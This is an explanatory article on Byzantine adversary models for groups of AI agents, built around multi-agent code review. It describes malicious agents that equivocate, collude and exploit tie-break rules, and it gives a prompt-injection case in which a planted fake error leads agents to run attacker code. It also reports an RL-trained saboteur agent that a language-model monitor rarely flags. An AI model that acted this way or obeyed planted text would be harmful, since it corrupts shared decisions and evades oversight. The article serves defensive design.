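# Arbitrary deviation by malicious AI instances as an adversary model

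## Groups of AI instances and the assumptions made about faulty ones

An adversary model is a set of assumptions about what the bad members of a group can do and how many of them there may be. Engineers who build systems of cooperating computers write these assumptions down first, because any proof that the system works depends on them. The strongest model in common use comes from distributed computing, the branch of computer science that studies machines that cooperate by sending messages. It allows a bad member to do anything instead of following its code. Since about 2024, researchers have applied this model to groups of AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads, decides and acts with some independence.

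Suppose, for example, that a company uses several AI agents to review proposed changes to its product's source code. Each agent checks a change for bugs and security holes, then sends its verdict, approve or reject, to all the others. There is no head reviewer to keep an official count, so each agent counts the verdicts it has received. If enough of them are approvals, it releases the change to the part of the company's servers that it manages.

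Companies have come close to this in practice. At Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, up to seven specialised AI reviewers examine a change and a coordinating agent merges their findings into one comment. The system approves clean code and blocks changes that have serious problems, according to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has agents search each change for bugs in parallel, while other agents vote on each finding. Any finding still open blocks the change. A classifier then decides whether two people, one person or nobody must approve, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026). By November 2026 PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, was letting an AI reviewer approve changes from its own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings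 Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). These systems are more complicated than the example. The Claude Code agents vote on individual bug reports rather than on the whole change, and Cloudflare's coordinator has a power that no reviewer in the example has.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI agent, with its own context (the text it is working from), inputs and messages. Instances count separately even if they share the same weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, likewise defines such a system by which participants can affect one another, regardless of how many models they run on. The *protocol* is the set of rules for what each instance should send and do, given what it has received. In the example, the protocol requires a reviewer to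 read the change, send the same verdict to everyone, and release the change only if there are enough approvals.

An *honest* instance follows the protocol but may still be mistaken, like a reviewer that overlooks a security hole and approves in good faith. A *malicious* instance works under an adversary's direction or pursues some end of its own against the protocol. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) use "Byzantine" for both agents that follow the protocol but answer wrongly and agents that break it, and they assume that the other agents cannot tell the two apart. The distinction still matters because a malicious reviewer can send different verdicts to different recipients, whereas an honest reviewer that overlooks a bug sends everybody the same wrong one.

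### Why use several instances

The oldest reason for using a group is redundancy. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, wrote that, apart from using intrinsically reliable circuits, they knew only one way to build a reliable computer, which was to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose the same arrangement for AI models. They cite the Space Shuttle, whose flight control system ran four synchronized computers, excluded by vote any that disagreed with the rest, and kept a fifth as a backup.

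Voting of this kind assumes, as Lamport and colleagues state, that all working processors produce the same output when given the same input. But two honest language-model reviewers may disagree about the same change. Conversely, Yang and colleagues warn that shared models or sources can make agreement among instances look like stronger evidence than it is.

Cloudflare's reviewers instead each cover a different area, such as security, performance, documentation or release management. A specialist can examine its area in more depth, but the group loses some redundancy. If only one reviewer looks at security, no other reviewer checks its opinion on security, even if many others approve the change on other grounds.

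The volume of work also leads companies to use groups of instances, because many can work at the same time. Osmani and colleagues report that changes to Anthropic's main shared repository rose from about 2,500 per day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Claude Code has a separate repository under similar pressure, and they say that it is extremely difficult, if not impossible, for people to read changes line by line at that pace.

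### Safety, liveness and validity

Designers want a protocol to provide two guarantees. *Safety* means that the group never makes a wrong decision, as defined by the designers in advance. In code review, the clearest example of a wrong decision is a split, in which one honest reviewer releases a change and another permanently rejects it, leaving the company's servers running two different programs. *Liveness* means that the group eventually decides something. It is easy to guarantee safety alone by having reviewers never decide, or liveness alone by having them release every change immediately.

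A group can avoid splits and always finish, yet still produce worthless reviews, as it would if the protocol had every reviewer reject every change unread. *Validity* is the further requirement that the decided value be acceptable, for example one that an honest instance proposed. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) uses this version of validity in its experiments on language-model agents. Each honest agent starts with a number between 0 and 50. A run counts as valid consensus only if all the honest agents end on the same number and at least one of them started with it. A run that reaches the fifty-round limit without a decision is a failure of liveness.

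When the only verdicts are approve and reject, this requirement constrains the outcome only if the honest reviewers all agree. For example, the group must not reject if they all approve, but either outcome is valid if they disagree.

Lamport and colleagues break the problem down by sender. In terms of code review, they require all honest reviewers to record the same verdict for each colleague and, if that colleague is honest, to record the verdict it sent. The honest reviewers then hold the same list of verdicts and apply the same counting rule to it, so they all reach the same decision.

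These guarantees do not make the group's verdicts correct. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and their solution only ensures that every processor uses the same value. Similarly, if every honest reviewer overlooks the same security hole, the group can release software that contains it while still satisfying safety, liveness and validity.

### Network timing and signatures

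How far a protocol can secure these guarantees depends partly on the network. In a *synchronous* network every message arrives within a known maximum time, so silence carries information. Lamport and colleagues give the arithmetic. Let μ be the longest time that an honest machine needs to produce and deliver a message, and τ the largest difference between two honest machines' clocks. A message that the sender should start on at time T will then arrive by

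T + μ + τ

on the receiver's clock. If writing and delivering a review never takes more than ten minutes, and clocks differ by at most one minute, then a review that should begin at noon arrives by 12:11. If it does not, something is wrong with the sender.

An *asynchronous* network has no such maximum, so a reviewer that has heard nothing from a colleague cannot know whether the colleague has stopped, is holding back on purpose, or is still reading. *Partial synchrony* lies between the two. deVadoss and Artzt describe it as messages arriving reasonably fast most of the time. A common formal version assumes a maximum delay that holds from some unknown moment onwards. Protocols for such networks typically guarantee safety at all times, but liveness only once messages arrive on time.

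For AI instances, μ is the difficult quantity because it includes the time needed to generate the message. A reviewer that runs tests or reads a long file may take a minute or several hours. A short deadline makes slow honest reviewers look faulty, but under a long one a silent malicious reviewer can delay everyone.

*Digital signatures* address a different weakness, which is that a reviewer cannot verify secondhand reports. Suppose reviewer C sends "approve" to A and "reject" to B, which computer scientists call equivocation. If B tells A that C rejected the change, A cannot tell whether C sent two verdicts or B is lying. A signature is extra data that C computes from its message using a secret that only C holds. Lamport and colleagues require that no faulty machine can produce an honest machine's signature and that anyone can check whether a signature belongs to a message. If each signed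 verdict names the change, B can forward C's signed "reject" to A, who already holds C's signed "approve" and can now prove that C broke the protocol.

A signature shows only that someone with the right secret issued exactly this message, not that the verdict is sound. The requirement that signatures be unforgeable also doesn't cover those of malicious machines, which Lamport and colleagues allow to forge one another's signatures. Old signatures remain valid, so they recommend attaching sequence numbers to messages. In code review, an approval would have to name the exact version of the change, or an attacker could attach an old approval to a newer version. An attacker who takes control of a reviewer, perhaps through instructions hidden in a code comment, may also get that reviewer's genuine signature.

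### What an adversary model contains

A guarantee such as safety is always conditional. For example, if at most f of the n reviewers are malicious, if they can take only specified actions, and if the network is synchronous, then no two honest reviewers reach opposite decisions. The adversary model consists of the conditions on the malicious reviewers. The designer assumes a value of f beforehand, and the honest instances do not know which of the others are malicious. Classical theory gives exact limits on how large f may be for a given n, but no estimate of how many malicious instances to expect.

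Adversary models differ most in what they let a faulty instance do. In the mildest, it can only stop or have some of its messages go missing. Others let it deviate only when it gains from deviating. The strongest puts no restriction on its behaviour. Lamport and colleagues say that handling arbitrary malfunction inherently takes a lot of resources, and their solutions need many messages and several rounds of relaying. They write that the only way to reduce these demands is to assume something about the type of failure. If that assumption is wrong, the protocol may fail. For example, a protocol that is safe when instances can only stop may break down when one of them lies.

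The name of an adversary model does not reliably indicate what the adversary can do. The "Byzantine" agents of Berdoz and colleagues can propose any value and adapt to what has happened so far, but they cannot send different messages to different recipients, forge identities or suppress messages, so Reviewer C's trick is impossible in that setting.

Yang and colleagues argue that a threat model must specify not only how many instances are malicious and what they can do, but also where the adversary sits, how persistent it is, and which party and property need protection. They distinguish four positions, all of which are possible in code review. An outsider may control a web page that the reviewers consult. A user may submit a poisoned change through the normal channel. An adversary may control one or more of the reviewers, or it may control shared infrastructure, such as the server that relays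 their votes. Limiting the number of malicious reviewers does little against an adversary who controls that server.

Who counts as a reviewer also matters. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* warns companies that requiring a certain number of approvals does not ensure that a person approves every change, because the code-hosting site GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the total.

### Where the strongest model came from

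The model began as a hardware problem. In the late 1970s, researchers at SRI International were working on a fault-tolerant computing project called SIFT. Redundant processors had to agree on the time or a sensor reading, and the obvious method was to exchange values and average them. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) pointed out that a faulty processor might send different values to different processors, so that each calculated a different average. They worked out exactly when the working processors can still agree, given a maximum number of faulty ones and no knowledge of which they are. Lamport recalled in a later note on the paper that designers had until then overestimated what a small redundant system could survive.

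The name "Byzantine fault" came two years later. Lamport thought the dining philosophers problem had attracted so much attention because it was told as a story, and he decided that this problem needed a story too. In his version, generals camped around an enemy city must agree on a plan by messenger, but some of them are traitors who "may do anything they wish". Lamport's note on the 1982 paper says that the generals were Albanian until his colleague Jack Goldberg reminded him that Albanians might read it. He made them Byzantine instead, and arbitrary faults have been called Byzantine faults ever since. The 1982 paper also extended the problem from broken machines to hostile ones. It considered a working processor controlled by a person trying to cause disruption, and noted that signatures then need cryptography, whereas much simpler ones are enough against random faults.

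The first systems to apply this adversary model to language-model agents include BlockAgents (2024), which coordinates the agents through a blockchain, a shared record that shows any tampering. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) complained that most frameworks still treated errors as unintentional hallucinations. They expected malicious agents to multiply as companies and individuals ran agents on open networks. Zheng, Chen and colleagues studied the reliability of agent groups from the same perspective in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, and by the spring of 2026 both Berdoz and colleagues and Lee and colleagues were running experiments with deliberately disruptive agents. The classical guarantees concern deterministic algorithms, and Berdoz and colleagues consider it unclear how those guarantees translate when the decisions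 come from language models, which respond to prompts and whose output varies by chance.

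## What it means for an instance to deviate arbitrarily

A malicious instance with an arbitrary fault may send or do anything. Computer scientists can't prove anything about such faults unless the definition also states who chooses the bad behaviour and which runs the guarantee covers.

Let Π be the protocol. The adversary picks a set B of at most f of the n instances, and a strategy σ that replaces Π for the members of B. The strategy takes everything that the members of B have seen so far and returns the message that each of them sends to each recipient, along with any other action. All other instances keep following Π. The protocol guarantees a property P, such as safety, if

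P holds for every B with |B| ≤ f, every strategy σ, every set of inputs, and every message timing that the network model permits.

If the instances make random choices, P is usually required to hold with high probability, whatever B and σ are. Lamport and colleagues state the condition in words, saying that the loyal generals must reach the same plan "regardless of what the traitors do".

"Arbitrary" means that a malicious instance can follow any strategy, not that it acts randomly. A reviewer could send random verdicts, but this is usually fairly harmless. It could also follow the protocol for months and cheat once. Because a single σ directs all of B, malicious reviewers can also coordinate their lies.

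The designer fixes Π first, so the adversary can choose σ knowing the rules. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, found a strategy of this kind against their own protocol, in which language-model agents vote on claims and sign the result. Eight honest agents had split five to three in favour of the verdict "insufficient". Two malicious agents then voted "support", which tied the vote at five each, and under the published tie-break rule "support" won. The protocol issued a valid certificate for the verdict that most of the honest agents had rejected. The theorems they had proved were all true, but none excluded this outcome. Xu and Ounis closed the gap with four lines of code that require a winning margin of at least one vote.

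The definition must also specify what the members of B can see. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) describes a full-information adversary, which sees every message and every instance's internal state. With private channels, the adversary learns only that two honest instances exchanged a message and how long the message was. In protocols that run in rounds, a *rushing* adversary reads the honest messages addressed to its instances before it sends its own for that round. A rushing reviewer C would wait for A's and B's verdicts before deciding what to tell each of them. The protocol of Xu and Ounis reached a signed decision on 72% of tasks when the malicious agents wrote without seeing the round's honest messages, and on 64% when they read those messages first.

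### What the adversary still cannot do

The adversary controls at most f instances. It cannot directly modify the others and can influence them only from outside, mainly through the messages its instances send. Lamport and colleagues also assume that a traitor cannot interfere with messages between two loyal generals or send messages under another general's name.

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) gives the adversary more power over the network. The adversary can coordinate the faulty machines, delay messages and slow down honest machines, though not forever. Castro and Liskov had in mind an attack on some earlier systems that relied on timing for their safety. An attacker could slow down honest machines until the others judged them faulty and excluded them, which is generally easier than taking control of an honest machine.

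Most models also limit the adversary's computing power, so that it has only a tiny chance of forging an honest machine's signature. Castro and Liskov count a machine as non-faulty only if it follows the algorithm and no attacker can forge its signature. If an attacker has copied a reviewer's signing key, the reviewer therefore belongs to B, even if its software still runs as the company installed it.

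The assumption that the adversary cannot rewrite honest instances is weakest for language models. An ordinary server treats a message as data, so reading it doesn't change the server's program, but a language model reads messages from other instances in the same context as its instructions. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, let a malicious agent influence three honest ones only by sending them messages and declaring its own answers. The accuracy of the honest agents' majority vote on multiple-choice questions still fell from 69% to 25%.

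Those honest agents kept to the debate procedure, so they were mistaken rather than malicious. But if a message from C led reviewer A to drop the procedure and approve whatever C approves, reviewer A would also belong to B, and the designer would have to count it towards f.

### When the adversary chooses its instances

Under *static* corruption, the adversary picks B before the run starts and cannot change it. An *adaptive* adversary picks its instances during the run, up to f in total, using what it has learned so far. A *mobile* adversary can also give up some instances and take others. It never holds more than f at once, but over time it may hold every instance.

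Abraham points out that static corruption is a sufficient assumption if the protocol is deterministic, because the adversary can work out in advance which instances it will want to control. The timing of its choice matters once a protocol uses randomness. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, the adversary can control 20 of them, and each change goes to seven reviewers drawn at random. If the adversary must choose its 20 before the draw, malicious reviewers form a majority of the seven in about 2.8% of draws. If it can choose after the draw, it can control all seven every time.

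Language-model agents add randomness even where the protocol doesn't call for it, so a designer can't assume that a proof against static corruption also holds against an adaptive adversary.

Adaptive adversaries also differ in how quickly they take control of an instance. In Abraham's classification, a weakly adaptive adversary gains control only after the instance has sent all its messages for the round. A strongly adaptive one can erase messages that the instance sent before the takeover, if they have not yet arrived. Planted text resembles a weakly adaptive adversary because it takes effect only when a reviewer reads it and cannot retract verdicts the reviewer has already sent.

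Ostrovsky and Yung introduced mobile corruption in 1991. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues, in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited*, compare it to the spread of a virus or worm. The model limits how fast the adversary corrupts machines relative to how fast the defenders reboot them, but not the total number it corrupts.

For an AI instance, the closest equivalent of a reboot is restarting with an empty context. This removes planted text unless the text is in the instance's stored memory or in a file it will read again. Restarting doesn't remove a bad aim in the weights, because the instance loads the same weights each time. Abraham notes that a mobile adversary can accumulate the private keys of the instances it passes through, so a restarted reviewer would also need a new key.

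### What counts as the code of an AI instance

The classical definition compares a machine's behaviour with the algorithm it is supposed to run. For an AI instance, it is less clear what corresponds to the algorithm. An, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ACIARENA*, a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, describe an agent as having four parts: a policy π, which the language model provides, a role profile P, a memory M and a set of tools T. Given an instruction I, the agent produces the message

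m = π(I, P, M, T).

The attacks in the benchmark target different parts of this formula. An attacker may plant text in the instruction, the memory or the tool descriptions, rewrite the role profile, or alter the message m on its way to the next agent.

On the narrowest reading, only the weights are the code. An honest reviewer then runs the same code as one instructed to sabotage the review in its system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model). A second reading therefore includes the system prompt, which is where Berdoz and colleagues instructed their disruptive agents to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. The widest reading adds the surrounding program, which passes messages to the model, counts votes, holds the signing key and carries out the model's decisions according to the protocol.

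The surrounding program affects what a malicious instance can do. Suppose an ordinary program takes reviewer C's verdict and sends the same signed copy to everyone. If the model inside C becomes malicious, it can issue a wrong verdict but cannot equivocate. A model with direct access to a messaging tool can equivocate, and so can an attacker who controls C's computer.

There are at least three ways in which C might come to approve a change that contains a back door.

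**Replaced software.** An attacker may break into the computer on which C runs and replace its program. C then departs from its original code, and a check that the software is unchanged may detect the change. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) mentions this kind of break-in alongside two other routes: a company may bring in an agent from an untrusted supplier, or another organisation that runs some of the agents may itself be malicious.

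**Planted text.** An attacker may leave C's software alone and write something for C to read. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) assumes that all the agents are benign and that the adversary controls only files or web pages. In one attack, a user asks a group of agents to show the contents of a text file. The attacker has put a fake security error in the file, claiming that the reader must run the file as a Python program to view it. The file-reading agent passes this on, the coordinating agent mistakes it for a real error report, and another agent runs the file, which gives the attacker remote access to the user's computer.

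In tests by Triedman and colleagues, malicious web pages caused systems to run harmful code in 45–64% of attempts, averaged across models. The attack did not change any agent's weights, system prompt or program. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) calls an agent in this position "honest but vulnerable", because it does not intend to violate the user's goals but may mistake planted content for instructions.

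Ju and colleagues trained a malicious aim into an agent's weights. They first trained a model on logged transcripts to imitate the honest agents. They then used reinforcement learning to train the malicious agent against this imitation, rewarding it when the group failed. In the debates, a language-model monitor flagged the malicious agent only 13% of the time. If a company unknowingly installed a model like this, the weights would match the supplier's copy exactly. The agent would use the same interface as the other members and see only what an ordinary member sees.

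C departs from its program only when its software has been replaced. When planted text or a bad aim in the weights leads to the approval, C is still running the program that the company installed. But C departs from its *specification* in all three cases, because the company wanted a reviewer that judges each change on its merits. If the designer defined faults as departures from the program, a reviewer controlled by planted text would count as honest, and the guarantee would depend on its good behaviour. For AI instances, the designer therefore has to define faults as departures from the specification.

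Such a specification must cover more than the format of messages. Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, state two conditions for using an object x, such as a message or a capability description, as grounds for an action a:

Authorised(x, a) = Valid(x) and Allowed(x, a).

*Valid* means x meets the protocol's requirements on identity and format. *Allowed* means the current task gives x authority over the action a. A valid message may still claim an approval that its sender has no right to grant. In code review, for example, the documentation reviewer's approval might carry a genuine signature but have no authority over a change to the login system.

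Even a careful specification leaves hard cases. It can require C to apply the company's security rules, but a careless C and a malicious C may send the same approval. It may also be unclear which instance is at fault. In the text-file attack, the file-reading agent arguably did its job by reporting the file's contents, and the coordinating agent went wrong by acting on the report.

### What recent papers allow their malicious agents to do

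Some recent definitions are very broad and others very narrow. *BRA-Audit* (2026), which concerns where to place checks in a multi-agent workflow, calls an agent malicious if it produces corrupted information, whether the cause is an attacker, a hallucination or a faulty tool. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), a Byzantine agent always signals that it will cooperate and then defects. The table compares seven other threat models.

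| Work | Which agents count as bad | What they may do | What the model excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Ounis | Up to f agents, fewer than a third of the group | Deviate arbitrarily and coordinate; in the rushing version, read the round's honest messages first | Forged signatures |
| Wang and colleagues | One or more agents under an attacker's control | Send any response and collude; in the strongest version, know all the honest responses | Equivocation does not arise, because each agent reports to a single manager |
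| Lee and colleagues | Agents that break the protocol, and agents that follow it but answer wrongly | Give any answer; if they break the protocol, tell different neighbours different things | More than F bad agents among the neighbours of any reliable agent |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Agents with a disruptive system prompt | Propose any value with any justification, and adapt to earlier rounds | Equivocation, false identities, suppressed messages |
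| Ju and colleagues | One agent with a hostile aim in its weights | Persuade the others, with knowledge of their system prompts | Access to the others' weights or internal states |
| An and colleagues | One compromised agent | Act on planted text or a rewritten role, or pass on altered messages | Access to the system's internal workflow or the model's gradients |
| Liu and colleagues | One legitimate participant with standard privileges | Misuse anything that its role may normally publish or return | Collusion, stolen credentials, hacked computers |

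Xu and Ounis come closest to the classical definition. Lee and colleagues broaden it to include honest errors, so their bound F is not the same quantity as f. The broader definition suits their purpose because they want the agents to reach correct answers as well as withstand sabotage.

A restricted adversary is a reasonable choice for demonstrating a weakness. If agents that cannot equivocate can disrupt a group, as Berdoz and colleagues found, agents that can equivocate can do at least as much damage. However, a defence that stops a restricted adversary may fail against a freer one.

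Experiments also test particular strategies, whereas the definition covers all of them. Berdoz and colleagues tested one strategy, while Wang and colleagues search more widely by having the attacker refine its responses against a stand-in for the target system. A protocol that withstands every attack tried could still fail against another, so ruling that out takes a mathematical argument. Wang and colleagues also prove bounds on how far malicious responses can move the result under their own defence.

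### Whether to assume the worst

The main advantage of assuming arbitrary behaviour is that nobody has to predict the attack. A proof that covers every strategy also covers those no one has thought of yet. This is valuable with language-model agents because attackers can automate the search for new strategies, as Wang and colleagues and Ju and colleagues do.

The assumption also covers accidents, provided that no more than f instances go wrong at once. Castro and Liskov wanted protection against software errors as well as attacks, since both can make a machine behave arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues study an attacker that knows every honest response because a system's performance against it gives a lower bound on the system's security, though they consider this attacker unrealistic in many settings.

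Critics find the assumption too pessimistic. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog post about Castro and Liskov's paper, objects that many papers justify tolerating arbitrary faults by citing attacks and software errors, but offer no evidence. For language-model agents, there is now evidence that some attacks work, including those Triedman and colleagues carried out with planted files and web pages. That doesn't show that compromised agents will deviate in every way the adversary model allows. Many may issue bad verdicts without equivocating or coordinating, and a protocol with less overhead might be enough for those.

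The other common objection is the overhead, which *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2015), another blog post about the same paper, describes as steep. Castro and Liskov built a file system that tolerates arbitrary faults and found it only 3% slower than a standard one without replication, but that figure leaves out the additional machines. For AI instances, the additional copies are likely to be the main overhead, because each one has to read the material and reason about it. In the procedure of Lee and colleagues, agents score one another's answers and then revise their own, which takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents and T rounds. Seven agents would make 49 calls in three rounds, whereas a single agent could answer with one.

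The 2015 post also compares the approach to adding security to the front door while leaving the windows wide open. This objection is harder to answer. In the code review example, the protocol protects only the honest reviewers' decisions, so a malicious C can release anything to its own part of the company's servers without winning a vote. C could also leak the source code it reads, and Castro and Liskov acknowledge that their algorithm does not stop a faulty machine from leaking information to an attacker. A company worried mainly about such harms would probably do better to restrict what each reviewer can access.

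The worst-case assumption is easier to justify where a wrong joint decision would do serious harm. Lamport and colleagues accepted that engineers often assume a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. They rejected this assumption only for systems that need extremely high reliability, where they thought the full expense of handling incorrect responses was necessary.

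## Crash and omission faults compared with arbitrary ones

A group that only has to tolerate instances that go silent, not ones that lie, needs fewer members and a simpler protocol than one that must tolerate arbitrary faults. For AI instances, this smaller, simpler design is safe only if the faulty ones do nothing worse than go silent. From here on, f is the assumed maximum number of faulty instances, whatever the type of fault.

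### The ladder of fault classes

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, describe four "increasingly destructive" types of fault. In the mildest, the *crash fault*, an instance follows the protocol but may stop permanently at any moment. In an *omission fault*, the instance keeps following the protocol, but some of its messages go missing. Under *send omission*, reviewer C issues a verdict that never reaches a colleague. Under *receive omission*, a colleague's verdict arrives at C's computer, but C carries on as if it had not. *General omission* allows both. The other two types are arbitrary faults, with and without unforgeable signatures.

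*Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) places *timing faults* between omission and arbitrary faults. In a timing fault, an instance sends the right message at the wrong time.

Each class contains the milder ones. Zhang, Shen and Zhao (2022), in *Rational Uniform Consensus with General Omission Failures*, point out that a crashed instance is simply one that omits every message from then on. A message that never arrives is one that is infinitely late, and an instance that may do anything may also be late. In terms of the strategies open to a faulty instance,

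crash ⊂ send omission ⊂ general omission ⊂ timing ⊂ arbitrary.

General omission includes receive omission, but send omission does not, because an instance that receives no messages can still send them. A guarantee must hold for every strategy in the assumed class, so a protocol that withstands f arbitrary faults also withstands f crashes, though the reverse does not follow.

A crash fault is narrower than what programmers usually call a crash. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts in response to any internal failure before the effects become visible. A reviewer that runs out of memory, sends one garbled verdict and then stops does not meet this definition. In one crash model in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025), however, an instance may send any subset of its messages in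 the round in which it crashes. Reviewer C might therefore send its approval to A and crash before sending it to B, leaving A and B with different lists even though no reviewer sent a false message.

### What an honest instance can infer

The fault class determines what an honest reviewer can conclude from received and missing messages. The table assumes a synchronous network, where every message has a known deadline.

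| Assumed faults | What a missed deadline shows | What a received message shows |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The sender has stopped for good | The sender was following the protocol |
| Omission | The message went missing at the sender's end or the receiver's | The sender was following the protocol |
| Timing | The message is late and may still arrive | The content follows the protocol, though the timing may not |
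| Arbitrary | The sender is faulty and may be silent on purpose | At most, who sent it |

Under crash and omission faults, A can take C's message as C's real verdict and believe C's report of what B said, although an honest reviewer may still be mistaken.

Silence is harder to interpret under omission faults. If A hears nothing from C, then C may have failed to send or A may have failed to receive. Zhang and colleagues settle some of these cases by counting. Suppose that at most two of seven reviewers are faulty and that C has lost contact with three others. At least one of those three must be working properly, so C must be faulty. C can work this out itself, and in their protocol it then makes no decision.

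In an asynchronous network, nobody can reliably detect even a crash, as Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, state.

### How many crashes a group can survive

In a synchronous network, a group of n reviewers can tolerate any number of crashes f below n. Each reviewer sends its list of verdicts to all the others, adds whatever it learns from theirs, and repeats this for f + 1 rounds. With at most f crashes, at least one round has no crash. In that round every surviving reviewer sends its list to every other, so their lists become identical and remain so. The survivors then apply the same counting rule. The method works only because no reviewer puts a false verdict on its list.

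A protocol from the blog Decentralized Thoughts (2025) achieves the same tolerance for general omission faults, but guarantees agreement only among the non-faulty instances. This matters in code review because a reviewer that loses messages is still running and controls its part of the servers, so it might release a change that all the others have rejected.

A company would probably want *uniform* agreement, under which no two instances decide differently, whether they are faulty or not. Requiring uniformity can reduce the number of faults a system tolerates. According to *Multivalued Consensus* (2026), reliable broadcast, in which one sender's message must reach the whole group consistently, can tolerate send omissions by up to n − 1 of n instances. If a faulty instance's output must also bind the correct ones, the limit drops to fewer than half. Zhang and colleagues call uniform agreement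 meaningless under arbitrary faults, because a faulty instance can output anything.

Under partial synchrony, where a silent colleague may only be slow, a reviewer cannot insist on more than n − f verdicts, because the other f reviewers may never answer. Meanwhile, a colleague may be deciding on the basis of a different set of n − f verdicts. Two such sets have at least

(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

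members in common. To guarantee one common member, n − 2f must be at least 1, so

n ≥ 2f + 1.

In a group of five reviewers where up to two may crash, any two sets of three have at least one reviewer in common. If that reviewer follows the protocol, it will not support opposite decisions, so at most one of those decisions can succeed.

Dwork and colleagues prove that no protocol works with fewer. Suppose there are four reviewers, two of whom may crash, split into two pairs. If all four favour approval but the second pair has crashed, the first pair must eventually approve on its own, because it cannot wait forever and may not reject a change that everyone favours. By the same reasoning, if all four favour rejection and the first pair has crashed, the second pair must reject. Now suppose that nobody has crashed, the first pair favours approval, the second favours rejection, and the network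 delays all messages between the pairs until both have decided. Each pair sees what it would see if the other had crashed, so the first approves and the second rejects.

The protocol by Dwork and colleagues for 2f + 1 instances uses *locks* to prevent conflicting verdicts. The instances take turns as leader, and a leader may propose a verdict only if n − f instances find it acceptable. Instances that receive the proposal lock the verdict and send an acknowledgement, and the leader decides once it has f + 1 acknowledgements. An instance with a lock on "approve" does not find "reject" acceptable, so once f + 1 instances have locked "approve", at most n − f − 1 can support "reject", one fewer than a proposal needs. The same protocol handles omission faults. In a fully asynchronous network, however, earlier work cited by Dwork and colleagues shows that no deterministic protocol can tolerate even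 one crash.

### What one lie does

The proof for the lock protocol relies on a leader never sending two conflicting proposals in the same phase. Crashes and omissions can't cause conflicting proposals, but a malicious leader can send them.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a shortcut for the same protocol that makes the danger easier to see. An instance that has decided keeps announcing its decision, and any other instance may adopt it after receiving one announcement. This is sound under crash and omission faults, because only an instance that had the acknowledgements would announce a decision.

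Suppose five reviewers, A to E, use this protocol, which can tolerate two crashes. A change contains a back door, and A, B, D and E want to reject it. C has obeyed an instruction hidden in a code comment and announces that the group has decided to approve. The other four believe it and release the change. C could also split the group by announcing approval to A and B and rejection to D and E. For arbitrary faults, Dwork and colleagues require f + 1 matching announcements from different senders, so that at least one comes from an honest instance.

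Removing the shortcut doesn't solve the problem. Suppose three reviewers, one of whom may be faulty, each decide once they have two matching verdicts, including their own. A favours approval and B favours rejection. If C tells A "approve" and B "reject", A releases the change and B permanently rejects it. Their two sets of verdicts overlap, as the derivation requires, but only in C, the faulty reviewer. Under arbitrary faults, the overlap must contain an honest instance, which raises the requirement to 3f + 1 instances under partial synchrony.

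Arbitrary faults can occur without malice. In July 2008, a handful of messages with a single corrupted bit led to an eight-hour outage of Amazon's S3 storage service.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that vote on each step of a task, classifies wrong model answers as crash faults and concludes that 2f + 1 agents are enough. A majority vote among 2f + 1 agents can outvote f wrong answers if a trusted program counts all the votes and the other agents agree on the right answer. But the crash bound doesn't justify the paper's conclusion, because a crash-tolerant system with five agents and f = 2 may proceed after three replies, and two of those could be wrong.

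### Counting different faults separately

A designer who expects some crashes and a few lies need not treat every faulty instance as the worst kind. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2022), in *Basilic*, use three separate limits for a partially synchronous network with signed messages:

- t instances may behave arbitrarily.
- d instances are *deceitful*: they may send conflicting messages that help to cause a disagreement, but otherwise follow the protocol.
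- q instances are *benign*: they may crash or send stale or invalid messages, but never conflicting ones that could split the group.

Let h be the number of instances that must support a decision. The protocol can finish only if enough instances remain when the benign and arbitrary ones stay silent, so

h ≤ n − q − t.

To prevent a split, h must also be too large for two camps to reach at once. The deceitful and arbitrary instances can support both camps, while everyone else supports one at most. The two camps therefore have at most n + d + t supporters between them, counting the liars twice, and a split is impossible if

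h > (n + d + t)/2.

Both conditions can hold only if n − q − t > (n + d + t)/2, which simplifies to

n > 3t + d + 2q.

With one fault of each kind, n must exceed 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, so the group needs seven instances. The first condition gives h ≤ 5 and the second gives h > 4.5, so h must be 5. Treating all three faulty instances as arbitrary would require ten instances.

A deceitful instance adds only 1 to the requirement because its conflicting signed verdicts can be used to prove that it lied. Suppose the benign reviewer and the arbitrary reviewer in this group of seven are both silent, while the deceitful one keeps sending conflicting verdicts. The four honest reviewers use those verdicts as proof and expel it. The threshold then falls from five to four, which the honest reviewers can reach by themselves.

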